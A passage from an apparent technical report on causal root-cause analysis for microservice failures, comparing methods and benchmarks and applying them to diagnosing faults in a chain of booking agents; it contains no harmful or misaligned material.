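Without D, PC could not have found the direction of any edge, because the chain from E through C to A, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which C causes both E and A all produce the same test results.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of metrics. In one widely used dataset, Train Ticket has 212 metrics, which makes 22,366 pairs. Testing every pair with just one other metric held fixed could take up to 4.7 million tests, and each test can give a wrong result by chance.

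Fast Causal Inference (FCI) works like PC but allows for hidden common causes. Granger methods instead draw an arrow from one metric to another if the first one's past values help predict the second.

### Taking the arrows from the calls

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition*, build the graph from knowledge of the system. Their method, CIRCA, starts from a call graph, which engineers can take from traces or documentation. It sorts the metrics of each service into traffic (the requests that come in), saturation (the use of resources such as memory), latency and errors. Fixed rules then supply the arrows:

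- Within a service, traffic affects the other three kinds, saturation affects latency, and both saturation and latency affect errors.
- A caller's traffic affects the traffic of the services it calls.
- The latency of a called service affects the caller's latency.
- The output of a called service affects the caller's output.

Somebody has to sort the metrics by hand, but only once for each type of system. For the Oracle database, Li and colleagues sorted 197 metrics, and the resulting graph had 2,641 arrows.

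The rules do not suit every program. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery*, Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) point out that load on a called service slows the caller only if the caller waits for the reply.

### A fault as an intervention

Older methods walk through the graph. Some start at the metric that raised the alarm and follow abnormal metrics back toward their causes until they find one with no abnormal cause. Others take random walks and identify the metrics they visit most as the root causes, or rank the nodes with PageRank.

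CIRCA uses an idea from causal inference. An intervention is a change from outside to the way a variable gets its value, and CIRCA treats a fault as an unplanned intervention on one or more metrics. If a metric's parents are its direct causes in the graph, then a metric *V* is a root cause exactly when:

*P*(*V* | parents of *V*) during the failure ≠ *P*(*V* | parents of *V*) in normal operation

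In other words, the metric no longer responds to its direct causes as it used to. Li and colleagues prove that this criterion is necessary and sufficient under the assumptions discussed below.

Suppose service A calls service B. B's latency is normally 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10. A's latency is 20 milliseconds plus B's, and the residual, the part this formula doesn't explain, has a standard deviation of 5. A's latency therefore averages 70 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 11.2 (the square root of 10² + 5²). Now B's latency jumps to 250 milliseconds and A's to 270.

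| Metric | Normal average (ms) | During the failure (ms) | Distance from the average | Distance from the value its parents predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's latency | 50 | 250 | 20 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations |
| A's latency | 70 | 270 | 17.9 standard deviations | 0 |

Both metrics look extremely abnormal on their own. But A takes 270, which is the expected value when B is at 250. A's residual is therefore zero, and B is the root cause. B has no parents in this small graph. If the graph also contained B's processor load, and that load explained the jump, the method would identify the processor as the root cause instead.

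CIRCA estimates each metric's expected value with a regression fitted to data from before the failure (two hours by default). It then scores the metric by its largest deviation from the expected value during the failure, measured in standard deviations of the residual.

The regression is reliable only within the range of the data it was fitted to. Suppose A times out its call to B after 200 milliseconds, retries once and waits for the second attempt to finish. A then takes 20 + 200 + 250 = 470 milliseconds. Before the failure, B was never slow enough to trigger a retry, so the regression still predicts 270. A's residual is 200 milliseconds, or 40 standard deviations, so A now outranks B even though A is working as designed.

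CIRCA corrects for this by favoring causes over effects. It raises each abnormal metric's score by the highest score among the metrics that directly depend on it. If one of those metrics is normal, CIRCA searches further down the graph. With this adjustment, B's score becomes 20 + 40 = 60, and A's stays at 40.

Li and colleagues tested CIRCA on 99 failures of Oracle databases at a large bank. It ranked a true root-cause metric first in 40.4% of cases, compared with 32.3% for NSigma, the best competing method, which uses no graph. Most of the gain came from the correction, since the regression scored only 32.8% without it. Li and colleagues say the correction needs testing on more real data.

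In simulations, where the relations were linear and the graph was exactly right, the regression alone came very close to the best possible result. The criterion therefore works when the model of normal operation is accurate, but such a model is hard to get for a real system.

### What the criterion assumes

One assumption is that the graph has no hidden common causes. Suppose A and B share a machine whose processor nobody monitors, and an overload there adds 100 milliseconds to the work of each. Both residuals are abnormal, so the method reports two root causes and misses the machine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their Oracle graph has this weakness, because some of its quantities have no metric.

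The method also assumes that the mechanism producing the metrics doesn't change before the fault. If a new release of A raised its own time from 20 milliseconds to 60 halfway through the two hours, no single formula would describe normal operation. The method also needs enough data to estimate the relations, including data from the failure, which is limited because engineers try to end the failure quickly.

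Two further assumptions are that the graph has no loops and that a fault visibly changes the metric it acts on, given the values of that metric's parents. A wrong ticket that leaves every metric normal violates the second assumption.

### RCD and the search for changed metrics

PC uses most of its computation on arrows unrelated to the fault. Ikram and colleagues avoid this with Root Cause Discovery (RCD). They combine the data from before and during the failure and add a variable, F, which is 0 before the failure and 1 during it. A metric is a root cause if it still depends on F given the values of its parents.

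In the example of A and B, both latencies depend on F, since both rose when F changed. But if we compare only moments when B took equally long, A's latency does not depend on F, so RCD drops A and keeps B.

RCD splits the metrics at random into small groups (five metrics each in the experiments) and runs this test within each group. The metrics that remain tied to F go into the next round, until only a few are left. If A and B land in different groups, both survive the first round, and RCD separates them when a later round puts them in the same group. With 500 metrics, RCD took about 22 seconds, while a single run of the full search took more than two and a half hours.

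On simulated data, RCD ranked the true root cause first 98% of the time, but it had 10,000 samples from the failure, which would take almost three hours to collect at one per second. On Sock Shop, a small web shop used for testing, Ikram and colleagues collected five minutes of normal data and five minutes of faulty data per failure. With that data, RCD ranked the true root cause first between 11% and 71% of the time, depending on the service and the fault.

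The random groups also make RCD unstable. *Efficient Fault Localization in a Cloud Stack Using End-to-End Application Service Topology* (2025) reports that RCD can return different root causes each time it runs on the same data, and proposes a version that takes the system's structure into account.

Ikram and colleagues also applied RCD to three real outages in a system with 25 services. In one, the top-ranked cause was a cache that had not failed, and they suspect that a hidden variable affected both the cache and the faulty service. In another, a faulty update had broken an Amazon Web Services component outside the monitored system. RCD identified the metrics of the service that used this component, which was the closest answer the data allowed, although the engineers had already examined that service and found nothing wrong.

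### Counterfactual attribution

Another approach estimates how much of A's delay would have disappeared if B had behaved normally. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) laid the groundwork for this approach in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*. The method needs a known causal graph and a model of how each metric depends on its parents. The part of a metric that its parents do not explain is called its noise. Suppose A takes 270 milliseconds and B takes 250 instead of its usual 50, so that B's noise is +200 and A's is 0. Replacing B's noise with a typical value lowers A's predicted latency to 70 milliseconds, while replacing A's own noise changes almost nothing, so the method attributes the delay to B.

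Two causes can also combine. Suppose B's noise is +100 and A's is +100, so A again takes 270 milliseconds, and the alarm goes off above 200. Fixing either one brings A down to 170 and stops the alarm, so whichever the analyst fixes first appears to be the only cause. The method therefore uses Shapley values, from game theory, to average each metric's effect over every possible order of fixing them. In this example, it attributes half of the alarm to A and half to B.

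Ten metrics can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes an alternative that gradually moves all the noise terms from their observed values to normal ones and adds up how strongly each affects the result along the way. If the graph is unknown, the method in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) learns one first, so any mistakes in the learned graph carry over into the attribution.

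*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the original approach assumes the fault is not in the graph's arrows. If a new release makes A call B twice for every request, both services may be healthy, but the effect of B's latency on A has changed. The 2023 method also estimates such changes.

Counterfactuals, like CIRCA's regression, can go wrong when values fall outside the training data. In the retry example, the training data has no case of B taking 250 milliseconds, so the model attributes the extra 200 milliseconds to A's noise and divides the blame between A and B. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) shows that this error grows with the distance between normal and abnormal data. The paper's own method estimates what would happen if B returned to normal, so the model only has to predict A's latency when B takes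 about 50 milliseconds, which is common in the training data.

### NSigma and BARO

NSigma doesn't use a graph. It measures how many standard deviations each metric has moved from its earlier average and ranks the metrics by that number. In the latency table, it correctly ranks B first, with a score of 20, and A second, with 17.9. A's usual variation includes both its own noise and B's, so the same 200-millisecond jump is slightly less unusual for A. The metric that a fault acts on directly often changes most, but an effect can look more abnormal than its cause, as A does in the retry example.

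BARO does much the same with the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. Both are less sensitive to a few extreme values than the average and the standard deviation.

### Thirty methods on the same data

Pham and colleagues compared nine methods for learning causal graphs and twenty-one for locating root causes. They tested graph learning on simulated data, where the true arrows are known, and scored it with F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. If the true graph has 20 arrows and a method reports 20, half of them correct, the method's F1 is 0.5.

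With default settings, the highest score for any method was 0.54, on a ten-node graph. PC scored 0.49 on one set of ten-node graphs and 0.38 on 50-node graphs from the same generator. When Pham and colleagues ignored the directions of the arrows, PC's scores rose to 0.65 and 0.47, which means many of its mistakes were in the directions. Tuning the settings helped mostly on small graphs.

They tested fault localization on simulated data and on three applications (Sock Shop, Online Boutique and Train Ticket) with known faults injected. Under their score, Avg@5, a method gets 1 if it ranks the faulty service first, 0.6 if third, and 0 if the service is not in the top five. The table shows the results on Train Ticket with the correct failure time and with a time 60 seconds too late. The right-hand columns average the published scores for five kinds of fault.

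| Method | Processor faults | Processor faults, 60 s late | All faults | All faults, 60 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| NSigma | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| CIRCA | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| CausalRCA | 0.53 | not applicable | 0.25 | not applicable |
| RCD | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| PC with PageRank | 0.07 | not applicable | 0.10 | not applicable |
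| Random choice | 0.07 | not applicable | 0.07 | not applicable |

CausalRCA, which learns its graph with a neural network, does not need to know when the failure began. Neither does PC with PageRank.

Most methods that learned a full graph and then walked through it did about as well as random choice, including on the smaller applications. BARO and NSigma, which don't use a graph, had the best results on Train Ticket and finished in about a hundredth of a second, while CIRCA took more than an hour.

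However, this was not a fair test of CIRCA's main idea, because Pham and colleagues had no call graph for these applications and gave CIRCA an error-prone graph learned by PC instead. The study does show how CIRCA performs without knowledge of the system's structure, which many potential users lack. The faults also suit methods without a graph, because deliberately overloading a processor produces a large jump in the root-cause metric itself.

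### Why sixty seconds matter

If an analyst sets the failure time 60 seconds too late, the first minute of the failure counts as normal operation. Suppose the monitoring system measures B's latency every second and the baseline is ten minutes long. One-tenth of the baseline measurements are then about 250 milliseconds, which raises the average from 50 to 70 milliseconds and the standard deviation from 10 to about 61. B's latency of 250 milliseconds during the failure is now only about 3 standard deviations above the average, instead of 20.

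A's jump also shrinks to about 3, as does any other large jump that began at the same time, because 3 is the limit for a jump of any size when a tenth of the baseline is faulty. NSigma can then no longer identify which metric changed most. CIRCA has a similar problem because it also relies on averages and standard deviations.

The extra minute has little effect on the median and the interquartile range. In the same example, B's distance from the median falls only from about 15 interquartile ranges to 13, which explains why BARO's scores barely change.

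Pham and colleagues chose 60 seconds because some monitoring systems record metrics only once a minute. Missing the start of a failure by a single measurement could therefore ruin the result.

### What later work has changed

BARO's lead depends on which metrics the system records. Hu and colleagues ran it on a newer dataset from Online Boutique that includes disk and network-socket metrics for every service. Its Top@1 fell from 74% to 14% because it ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the fault was. The right service was usually still among its top three. A simple rule that also uses no graph, and picks the largest deviation measured in standard deviations, was right in 78% of the same cases, compared with 67% for CIRCA, so the lack of a graph does not explain BARO's drop.

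The audit also found software errors that had distorted earlier comparisons. In 50 of 125 cases from the older Online Boutique dataset, a duplicated column name made CIRCA fail without reporting an error and return the services in the order of the input file. Fixing this raised its Top@1 from 43% to 67%. CausalRCA failed in the same way with a newer library version. Scores from a single study therefore deserve some caution, and the rankings of methods also change between test systems.

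Newer methods can work with a less complete graph. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu, in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery*, learn a partial graph before the failure and leave edges undirected where the data cannot determine their direction. They criticize earlier methods for needing either the full graph or a large amount of data from after the failure began. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, the doctoral thesis of the 2024 comparison's first author, still says it is unclear how effective causal methods are in practice.

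### The causal graph of a travel booking

These experiments used databases, web applications or simulated data, so they do not directly show how well the methods would work on AI agents. The latency example carries over easily to slow bookings. B is the time vendor 1's agent takes to reply, and A is the time the company's agent needs for the whole booking, both of which the company can measure. If A's residual is normal, the delay comes from vendor 1 or beyond. A trace gives nearly the same answer by subtraction, so the company gains little from the regression.

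The graph ends at vendor 1, just as the graph in the Amazon outage ended at the service next to the broken component. A method that works correctly would lead the company to contact vendor 1, even if the slow part is vendor 2's fare agent or the booking system.

If the vendors share their traces, the company can add more nodes to the graph. But an agent's calls vary between bookings, so the arrows from one booking may not fit the next. Agents also reply to each other with questions. For example, vendor 1's agent may ask which month the employee meant, and the company's answer then affects what vendor 1 does. This creates a loop, which the methods do not allow. An analyst can remove the loop by treating the request, the question and the answer as separate nodes, but fewer bookings will then share the same graph.

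### Turning text into a variable

A wrong date changes none of the usual metrics, but the company can use two variables from its comparison of bookings: whether a message contains an ambiguous date and whether the ticket matches the request. The graph then has an arrow from the first to the second, and CIRCA's criterion applies to counts as well as latencies.

Suppose the company makes 3,000 bookings a month, and only ambiguous dates lead to wrong tickets. This month, wrong tickets have doubled from 120 to 240. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

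| | Last month | This month, if the company's agent changed | This month, if the vendors' side changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings with an ambiguous date | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong tickets | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Share of ambiguous dates that led to a wrong ticket | 40% | 40% | 80% |

In the middle column, the company's agent sends twice as many ambiguous dates, and the vendors respond to them as they did before, so by the criterion the fault originates at the company's agent. In the right-hand column, the company's messages are unchanged but the response to them is different, so the fault originates at vendor 1 or beyond.

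The criterion finds what changed, which may differ from what is wrong. Even last month, 40% of the ambiguous dates led to wrong tickets. If that rate stays constant, a causal method treats it as normal operation and reports no fault, even though those tickets are still wrong.

Like comparing traces, this method needs many bookings that a program can check, because a single wrong ticket gives no distribution to compare. To study single failures, researchers have built causal graphs from transcripts of agent runs, using steps instead of metrics as the nodes.

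### A shared model as a hidden common cause

The company's agent and vendor 1's agent may both use the same language model. If that model becomes slow, vendor 1's agent replies late, and the company's agent takes longer to read the reply. Both residuals are abnormal, so a causal method identifies both agents as faulty, although neither has changed. The company can avoid this mistake by adding the model's response time to the graph, which it can measure from its own calls. But it needs to know that vendor 1 uses the same model, and vendor 1 may not disclose that.

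Wrong answers can have a common cause too. Two agents built on the same model may both tend to misread 03/04 as 4 March. Their mistakes would then occur together even if neither agent saw the other's work, and PC could draw a link between them. FCI is designed for such cases, but in the tests by Pham and colleagues its graphs were about as inaccurate as PC's.

### Unannounced changes of model

If a vendor's unannounced change of model causes the wrong tickets, it is the kind of intervention these methods are designed to detect, but the company has to know roughly when the change happened. If it notices the problem two weeks late, its baseline contains two weeks of faulty bookings, a far larger share than the single minute that made NSigma and CIRCA fail. BARO's median withstands some contamination, but not a baseline in which most of the bookings come from the new model.

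The criterion also flags harmless changes. If vendor 1 switches to a faster model, the criterion flags its agent even if every ticket is correct. If an unrelated failure happens the same week, the method may attribute it to vendor 1.

The company can reduce both problems by asking vendors to report the date of every change, even if they do not say what changed. It can then start a new baseline on that date and compare bookings before and after.

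## How accurate fault localization is on harder benchmarks

A method that often names the wrong service in an ordinary web application has little success to carry over to vendor agents. The scores reported so far come mostly from small test applications, and most methods do much worse on the harder tests researchers have built since.

### Faults introduced on purpose

To score a method, researchers have to know the right answer. In a real outage, the answer comes from the engineers' investigation, which may be incomplete. Researchers can avoid this problem with fault injection, in which they run an application normally for a while, cause a known fault in one service, and record the telemetry before and after. The method receives the recording and has to name the faulty service.

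Pham and colleagues produced the 735 failures in RCAEval this way. The failures come from Online Boutique, Sock Shop and Train Ticket.

| Set | Cases | Faults | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE1 | 375 | processor, memory, disk, network delay, lost packets | metrics |
| RE2 | 270 | the same five, plus overloaded sockets | metrics, logs, traces |
| RE3 | 90 | five kinds of programming error | metrics, logs, traces |

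For the resource faults, a program running alongside the service uses up its processor time, memory, disk or sockets. For the network faults, a tool delays or drops the service's packets. For RE3, the team edited the source code so that, for example, a function received a wrong value or was not called.

Many of the 735 cases repeat the same combinations of service and fault. RE1 includes each combination five times and RE2 three times, so their 645 cases cover at most 165 different combinations.

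One of the programming errors, an incorrect parameter value, resembles the travel agent's mistake of turning 4 March into 3 April. But Pham and colleagues expect such errors to show up as failed requests, error codes, delays or stack traces, which list the functions that were running when a program failed. A wrong date that the booking system accepts produces none of these signs.

### A rule that counts alerts

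In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA, to test their suspicion that the public benchmarks were too easy. SimpleRCA raises an alert when a metric leaves its usual range, when a service's slowest requests take about three times as long as normal, or when a service's log contains unusually many lines with words like "ERROR". It then names the service with the most alerts. In the failing-disk example, E might raise alerts for its disk, latency and log, C for latency and memory, and A for latency alone, so SimpleRCA would name E.

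The table compares SimpleRCA's Top@1 with that of a more advanced method on each benchmark. The RCAEval row averages six sets from RE2 and RE3.

| Benchmark | Advanced method | Its Top@1 | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCAEval | BARO | 24% | 58% |
| Nezha, Train Ticket | Nezha | 87% | 93% |
| Nezha, Online Boutique | Nezha | 93% | 91% |
| Eadro, Train Ticket | Eadro | 99% | 81% |
| Eadro, Social Network | Eadro | 97% | 83% |
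| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that simple rules match or beat advanced methods on these benchmarks, but the lower half of the table does not fully support this. They attribute Eadro's lead to the close similarity between the failures in its training and test data.

BARO was also a weak baseline on RCAEval, since newly added disk metrics had made its first choice much less accurate on two of the applications. Hu and colleagues ran more methods on RE2. CIRCA beat SimpleRCA by 67% to 47% on Online Boutique and by 78% to 24% on Sock Shop, but SimpleRCA won by 80% to 54% on Train Ticket. Another simple rule beat both on average and was right in 82% of the RE2 cases, against 66% for CIRCA. It looks for metrics whose peak after the fault is far above normal and picks the component with the largest relative change. So a simple rule can solve most of these cases, although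 it may have to be a different one from the rule Fang and colleagues chose.

They also looked at why the cases are easy. They compared the symptoms of every service in 737 cases, counting a symptom as pronounced if, for example, a relevant metric rose to twice its normal average:

- In 68% of cases, only the service with the injected fault had pronounced symptoms.
- In 18%, no service did.
- In 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one.

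In the first group, an engineer could find the fault by looking for the one abnormal service. In the second, finding the fault is close to impossible for any method. Only the third group resembles the slow web page, and it is the group causal methods are meant for.

### Failures that users would notice

Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. A load generator imitates customers who take different routes through the site, so requests reach 42 services and pass through up to seven levels of calls. Most older benchmarks have two to four levels. Each test consists of four minutes of normal operation and four minutes with a fault. The team reinstalls the whole application after each test.

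The benchmark includes only 1,430 of the 9,152 injected faults. The other 84.4% did not measurably lower the share of successful requests or slow requests down at the point where users enter the system. Overloading a processor or its memory almost never had either effect, because the service ran normally under mild overload and the operating system stopped the program causing a severe one. Many code changes had no effect because no request ran the changed code.

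The table shows how often each method ranked the faulty service in its top one, three or five suspects, and how long one diagnosis took.

| Method | First | First three | First five | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRCA | 37% | 50% | 64% | 36 |
| BARO | 36% | 50% | 58% | 1 |
| MicroDig | 35% | 61% | 67% | 19 |
| MicroHECL | 34% | 34% | 34% | 35 |
| SimpleRCA | 28% | 60% | 80% | 1 |
| CausalRCA | 22% | 40% | 42% | 927 |
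| ShapleyIQ | 22% | 36% | 52% | 43 |
| Eadro | 16% | 16% | 16% | 33 |
| DiagFusion | 13% | 17% | 22% | 3 |
| MicroRank | 4% | 18% | 25% | 36 |
| Nezha | 4% | 8% | 8% | 95 |
| ART | 4% | 8% | 10% | 8 |

Without SimpleRCA, the eleven methods average 21% accuracy. A random guess among 50 services would be right 2% of the time, so the methods do better than chance, but the best of them is still wrong in almost two of three cases. Eadro falls from 99% on its own benchmark to 16% here. Eadro, DiagFusion and ART learn from past failures, so their scores cover only the fifth of the cases they were not trained on.

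Accuracy varies widely between faults, which the averages don't show. When requests and replies are artificially delayed, ShapleyIQ nearly always ranks the right service first. BARO does well when a container, the isolated environment in which a service runs, suddenly stops. Almost every method fails completely when a clock is wrong or when the system that translates service names into network addresses returns random answers.

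These results come from a single application, and CIRCA and TraceRCA are not among the eleven methods. For agents, the selection of cases matters more. The filter checks only success rates and delays, so it would discard a fault that made Train Ticket sell a valid ticket for the wrong day. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can classify subtle but real problems as harmless. Their 21% is therefore an estimate for failures that noticeably affect success rates or delays.

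### Services with too little telemetry

Fang and colleagues examined 262 cases in which at least ten of the twelve methods, including SimpleRCA, had failed, and found three patterns among them.

The first is scale. CausalRCA needs more than 15 minutes to analyze eight minutes of data. With only four processor cores, the running time of most methods grows at least in proportion to the number of traces.

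The second is a wrong assumption about how faults look. Nezha, for instance, assumes that a fault makes certain events more frequent. When a service dies, it stops producing events, and Nezha treats the missing events as normal operation.

The third pattern is missing or contradictory telemetry, which Fang and colleagues call observability blind spots. They distinguish three kinds, and a vendor's agent can produce all of them:

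- A service stops emitting data, and the method doesn't treat the silence as a symptom. If vendor 1's agent crashes, its spans stop too, assuming the company received any.
- The fault lies in a component that nobody monitors. The benchmark deliberately includes faults in databases without monitoring. This is the usual position of a vendor's agent, and of every agent behind it.
- Two sources contradict each other, such as an error in the log of a request whose trace reports success. The booking has the same contradiction between a task marked "completed" and a ticket for the wrong day.

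The second kind is most harmful when a request passes to a vendor's agent. A method that ranks services by their own telemetry can then only select a neighbor as the root cause, as RCD did in the Amazon outage. In the booking, that neighbor is the company's own agent. If the company measures vendor 1's response times and errors itself, vendor 1 can appear in the ranking, but vendor 2 still cannot.

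Missing data is common even in benchmarks. By Fang and colleagues' standard, 733 of the 737 older cases lack at least one type of telemetry that a diagnosis might need. They recommend that researchers deliberately test methods on incomplete data, because production systems rarely have complete data.

### Does a lead on one system hold on another?

An engineer choosing a method will probably look at a ranking that averages results across several applications. Hu and colleagues examined how far such rankings can be trusted by running 16 methods on 778 cases from 11 applications or traffic scenarios in three benchmark families: RCAEval, OpenRCA and PetShop.

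They compared each average lead with the standard deviation of that lead across the applications. Two comparisons from RE1 show the difference. All figures are in percentage points of Top@1.

| Comparison | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA | +6.4 | +14.4 | +23.2 | +14.7 | 8.4 |
| RCD over CausalRCA | −7.5 | +21.3 | −4.8 | +3.0 | 15.9 |

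BARO wins on every application, with a lead larger than its spread. RCD is ahead only because of Sock Shop, and its lead is smaller than its spread. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads that exceeded their spread held on every system. Six of the eight leads that did not exceed their spread reversed on at least one system.

Part of this is arithmetic, because an average lead over three or four systems can hardly exceed the spread if the lead on one of them is far below zero. Comparing the lead with the spread is a good check on a claim that one method is better throughout a benchmark, but it doesn't predict which method will be better on a new system. Hu and colleagues left out each system in turn, ranked the methods on the others, and compared neighbors in the ranking on the system they had left out. The higher-ranked method was less accurate there in eight of 36 comparisons. This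 happened about equally often whether its lead on the other systems exceeded the spread (four of 19 comparisons) or not (four of 17).

The choice of input file can matter more than the choice of method. For Sock Shop and Train Ticket, RE1 contains two tables of metrics per failure, a raw export (more than 1,000 columns for Train Ticket) and a reduced table (about 200). The documentation describes the reduced table, but the program that comes with the benchmark reads the raw one.

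| Application and table | CIRCA's lead over RCD |
|---|---|
| Sock Shop, reduced | +31.5 |
| Sock Shop, raw | −9.6 |
| Train Ticket, reduced | +24.0 |
| Train Ticket, raw | −9.1 |

Both rows for each application use the same failures and methods, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the four results, since every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Two careful teams could follow the same release and reach opposite conclusions. Other researchers would struggle to notice this. Hu and colleagues could check the published files of 21 papers, and none of those papers provides every method's result for every case.

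If a vendor in a company's chain starts to report one more metric, or the same metrics in finer detail, a method could identify a different component as the root cause even if nothing in the chain has changed.

### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can read logs, write programs to analyze metrics and explain its answer in words, so researchers have also tried having it do the entire root-cause analysis. OpenRCA, a well-known test of this, has 335 cases, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). In each case, the model must identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it occurred. An answer earns full credit only if every requested part is right.

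The reference method, RCA-Agent, repeatedly uses one model call to plan the investigation and another to write and run Python code on the raw data, until it has an answer. On Microsoft's *OpenRCA* leaderboard, RCA-Agent with Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.69% of cases in January 2025. *OpenRCA*, a page on the benchmark-score site LLM Stats, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The two models may have used different tools, which could explain part of the gain. The statistical methods and simple rules that Hu and colleagues adapted to OpenRCA got at most 15.7% of cases completely right.

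A correct answer can still be a guess, so in *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) label both the fault and the path from it to the symptom. They know which fault they injected, so they can start there and check step by step which services it affected. This is easier than working backward from the symptom, which could have many causes. For the slow web page, the label would run from E to C to A.

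The new benchmark has 500 cases. The dataset's description, *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), lists 314 from Train Ticket, 132 from a hotel-booking application and 54 from OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. The longest path in a case has about 3.5 services on average and nine at most. Some cases have faults in two services at once. The benchmark excludes cases whose causal graph has a loop, so it doesn't cover agents questioning each other back and forth.

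Eleven leading models did as follows, on average:

| What the model had to get right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one faulty service | 76.0% |
| At least one faulty service, with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |
| The exact set of faulty services | 20.7% |

The gap between the first and last rows means that in more than half of all cases, a model found a faulty service but also blamed a healthy one or missed a second fault. The first row alone would overstate the accuracy of a model that lists many services. The paper calls the difference between the first two rows "ungrounded diagnosis". In about a fifth of the cases where a model named a faulty service, it failed to connect that service to the failure correctly. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests diagnosis in data-processing systems, cites a similar finding about coding agents that reach the right result by luck.

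Inside one company, a lucky guess about where a fault lies is still useful because the right team will investigate. But a vendor would want to see the reasoning before accepting blame, and without a verified causal path, the company has nothing to show the vendor.

Newer models seem to do somewhat better, but the evidence is thin. *Blast Radius Bench*, from the monitoring company Edge Delta and updated in October 2026, tests whether models can reconstruct the chain of a spreading failure from its telemetry. GPT-6 Astra leads 34 models with a score of 0.726, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 0.688, and the highest pass rate is 65%. But the benchmark has only 17 scenarios, and a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scores 0.626 while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 0.612, so many of the differences in the ranking are probably too small to mean much. The benchmark also has no common scale with OpenRCA 2.0, so the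 difference between 20.7% on OpenRCA 2.0 and 65% on *Blast Radius Bench* doesn't measure progress.

Several teams now give the model less freedom. *EviRCA* (2026) criticizes open-ended exploration as costly and unstable, so it uses ordinary code to detect the anomalies and extract the evidence, and a language model only for the final reasoning. *DAGR*, a system by Sinha, Harsh and colleagues that was partly developed at the video-analytics company Conviva, lets the model write the investigation as a short program without loops. The program can read data but not change anything, and it records the evidence for each step, so an engineer can check how it reached its answer. That record would also be useful to a company in a dispute with a vendor, but only for the parts of the problem that the company's own data covers.

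### What production use adds

Benchmarks may underrate these methods, because companies have reported real benefits from the same kind of data. Google's success with Dapper, for example, is evidence that tracing is useful, but it is little evidence for automatic rankings because Google's engineers read the traces themselves.

Automatic rankings do less well in tests on real failures. CIRCA's Top@1 of about 40% on the bank's database failures is close to the best result on the benchmark of 1,430 cases, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. Pham and colleagues object that nobody else can repeat tests on private data like this. *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, a company blog post from Traversal about incident investigation, warns that benchmark scores don't show a method is ready for production. It argues that such tests largely don't measure cause and effect, scale or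 system structure.

Top@1 is also a harsh measure, since an engineer can check more than the first suspect. If checking a service takes 15 minutes, an engineer using SimpleRCA's lists for the 1,430 cases would find the faulty service within 15 minutes in 28% of failures, within 45 minutes in 60% and within 75 minutes in 80%. In the remaining 20%, the engineer would spend 75 minutes checking five healthy services. Checking services in random order would find the faulty one among the first five only 10% of the time. Since diagnosis by hand can take hours, even a mediocre list could save a lot of time.

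The best method then depends on whether the engineer checks only the first suspect or works down the list. MicroHECL's first suspect is right more often than SimpleRCA's, but the rest of its list doesn't improve its accuracy. Fang and colleagues note that the usual scores ignore the effort of investigating each entry, which is easy to overlook when every entry belongs to the same company.

In an agent chain, checking the listed candidates takes much longer and the list is less useful. The wrong ticket has only four possible sources: the company's agent, vendor 1's agent, vendor 2's fare agent and the booking system. A random list of three would include the faulty one 75% of the time. The company can check its own agent in 15 minutes, but for the others it has to file a complaint and wait. From a list of vendor 1, vendor 2 and the booking system, it would learn little more than that its own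 agent is probably not to blame.

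## Finding the failing step in records of multi-agent runs

A ticket for the wrong day leaves few signs in metrics or span times, but the mistake is visible in the messages between the agents. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to find such mistakes automatically, a task they call failure attribution. A method receives the trajectory of a failed run, the ordered record of what the agents read, wrote and did. It has to name the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong.

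### Two definitions of the failing step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. They consider runs in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Now replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and call the resulting trajectory τ[*t*]. The failing step is then:

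min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ[*t*]) = 0 }

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If τ(1…*t*) is the run up to and including step *t*, and *c* is any way in which the system could have continued from there, their failing step is:

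min { *t* : *Z*(τ(1…*t*) + *c*) = 1 for every *c* }

Under this definition, the failing step depends on the agents' roles. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through. The verifier's step is the failing step, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

The two definitions can give different answers for the travel booking. Suppose vendor 1's agent needs the company's approval before it pays:

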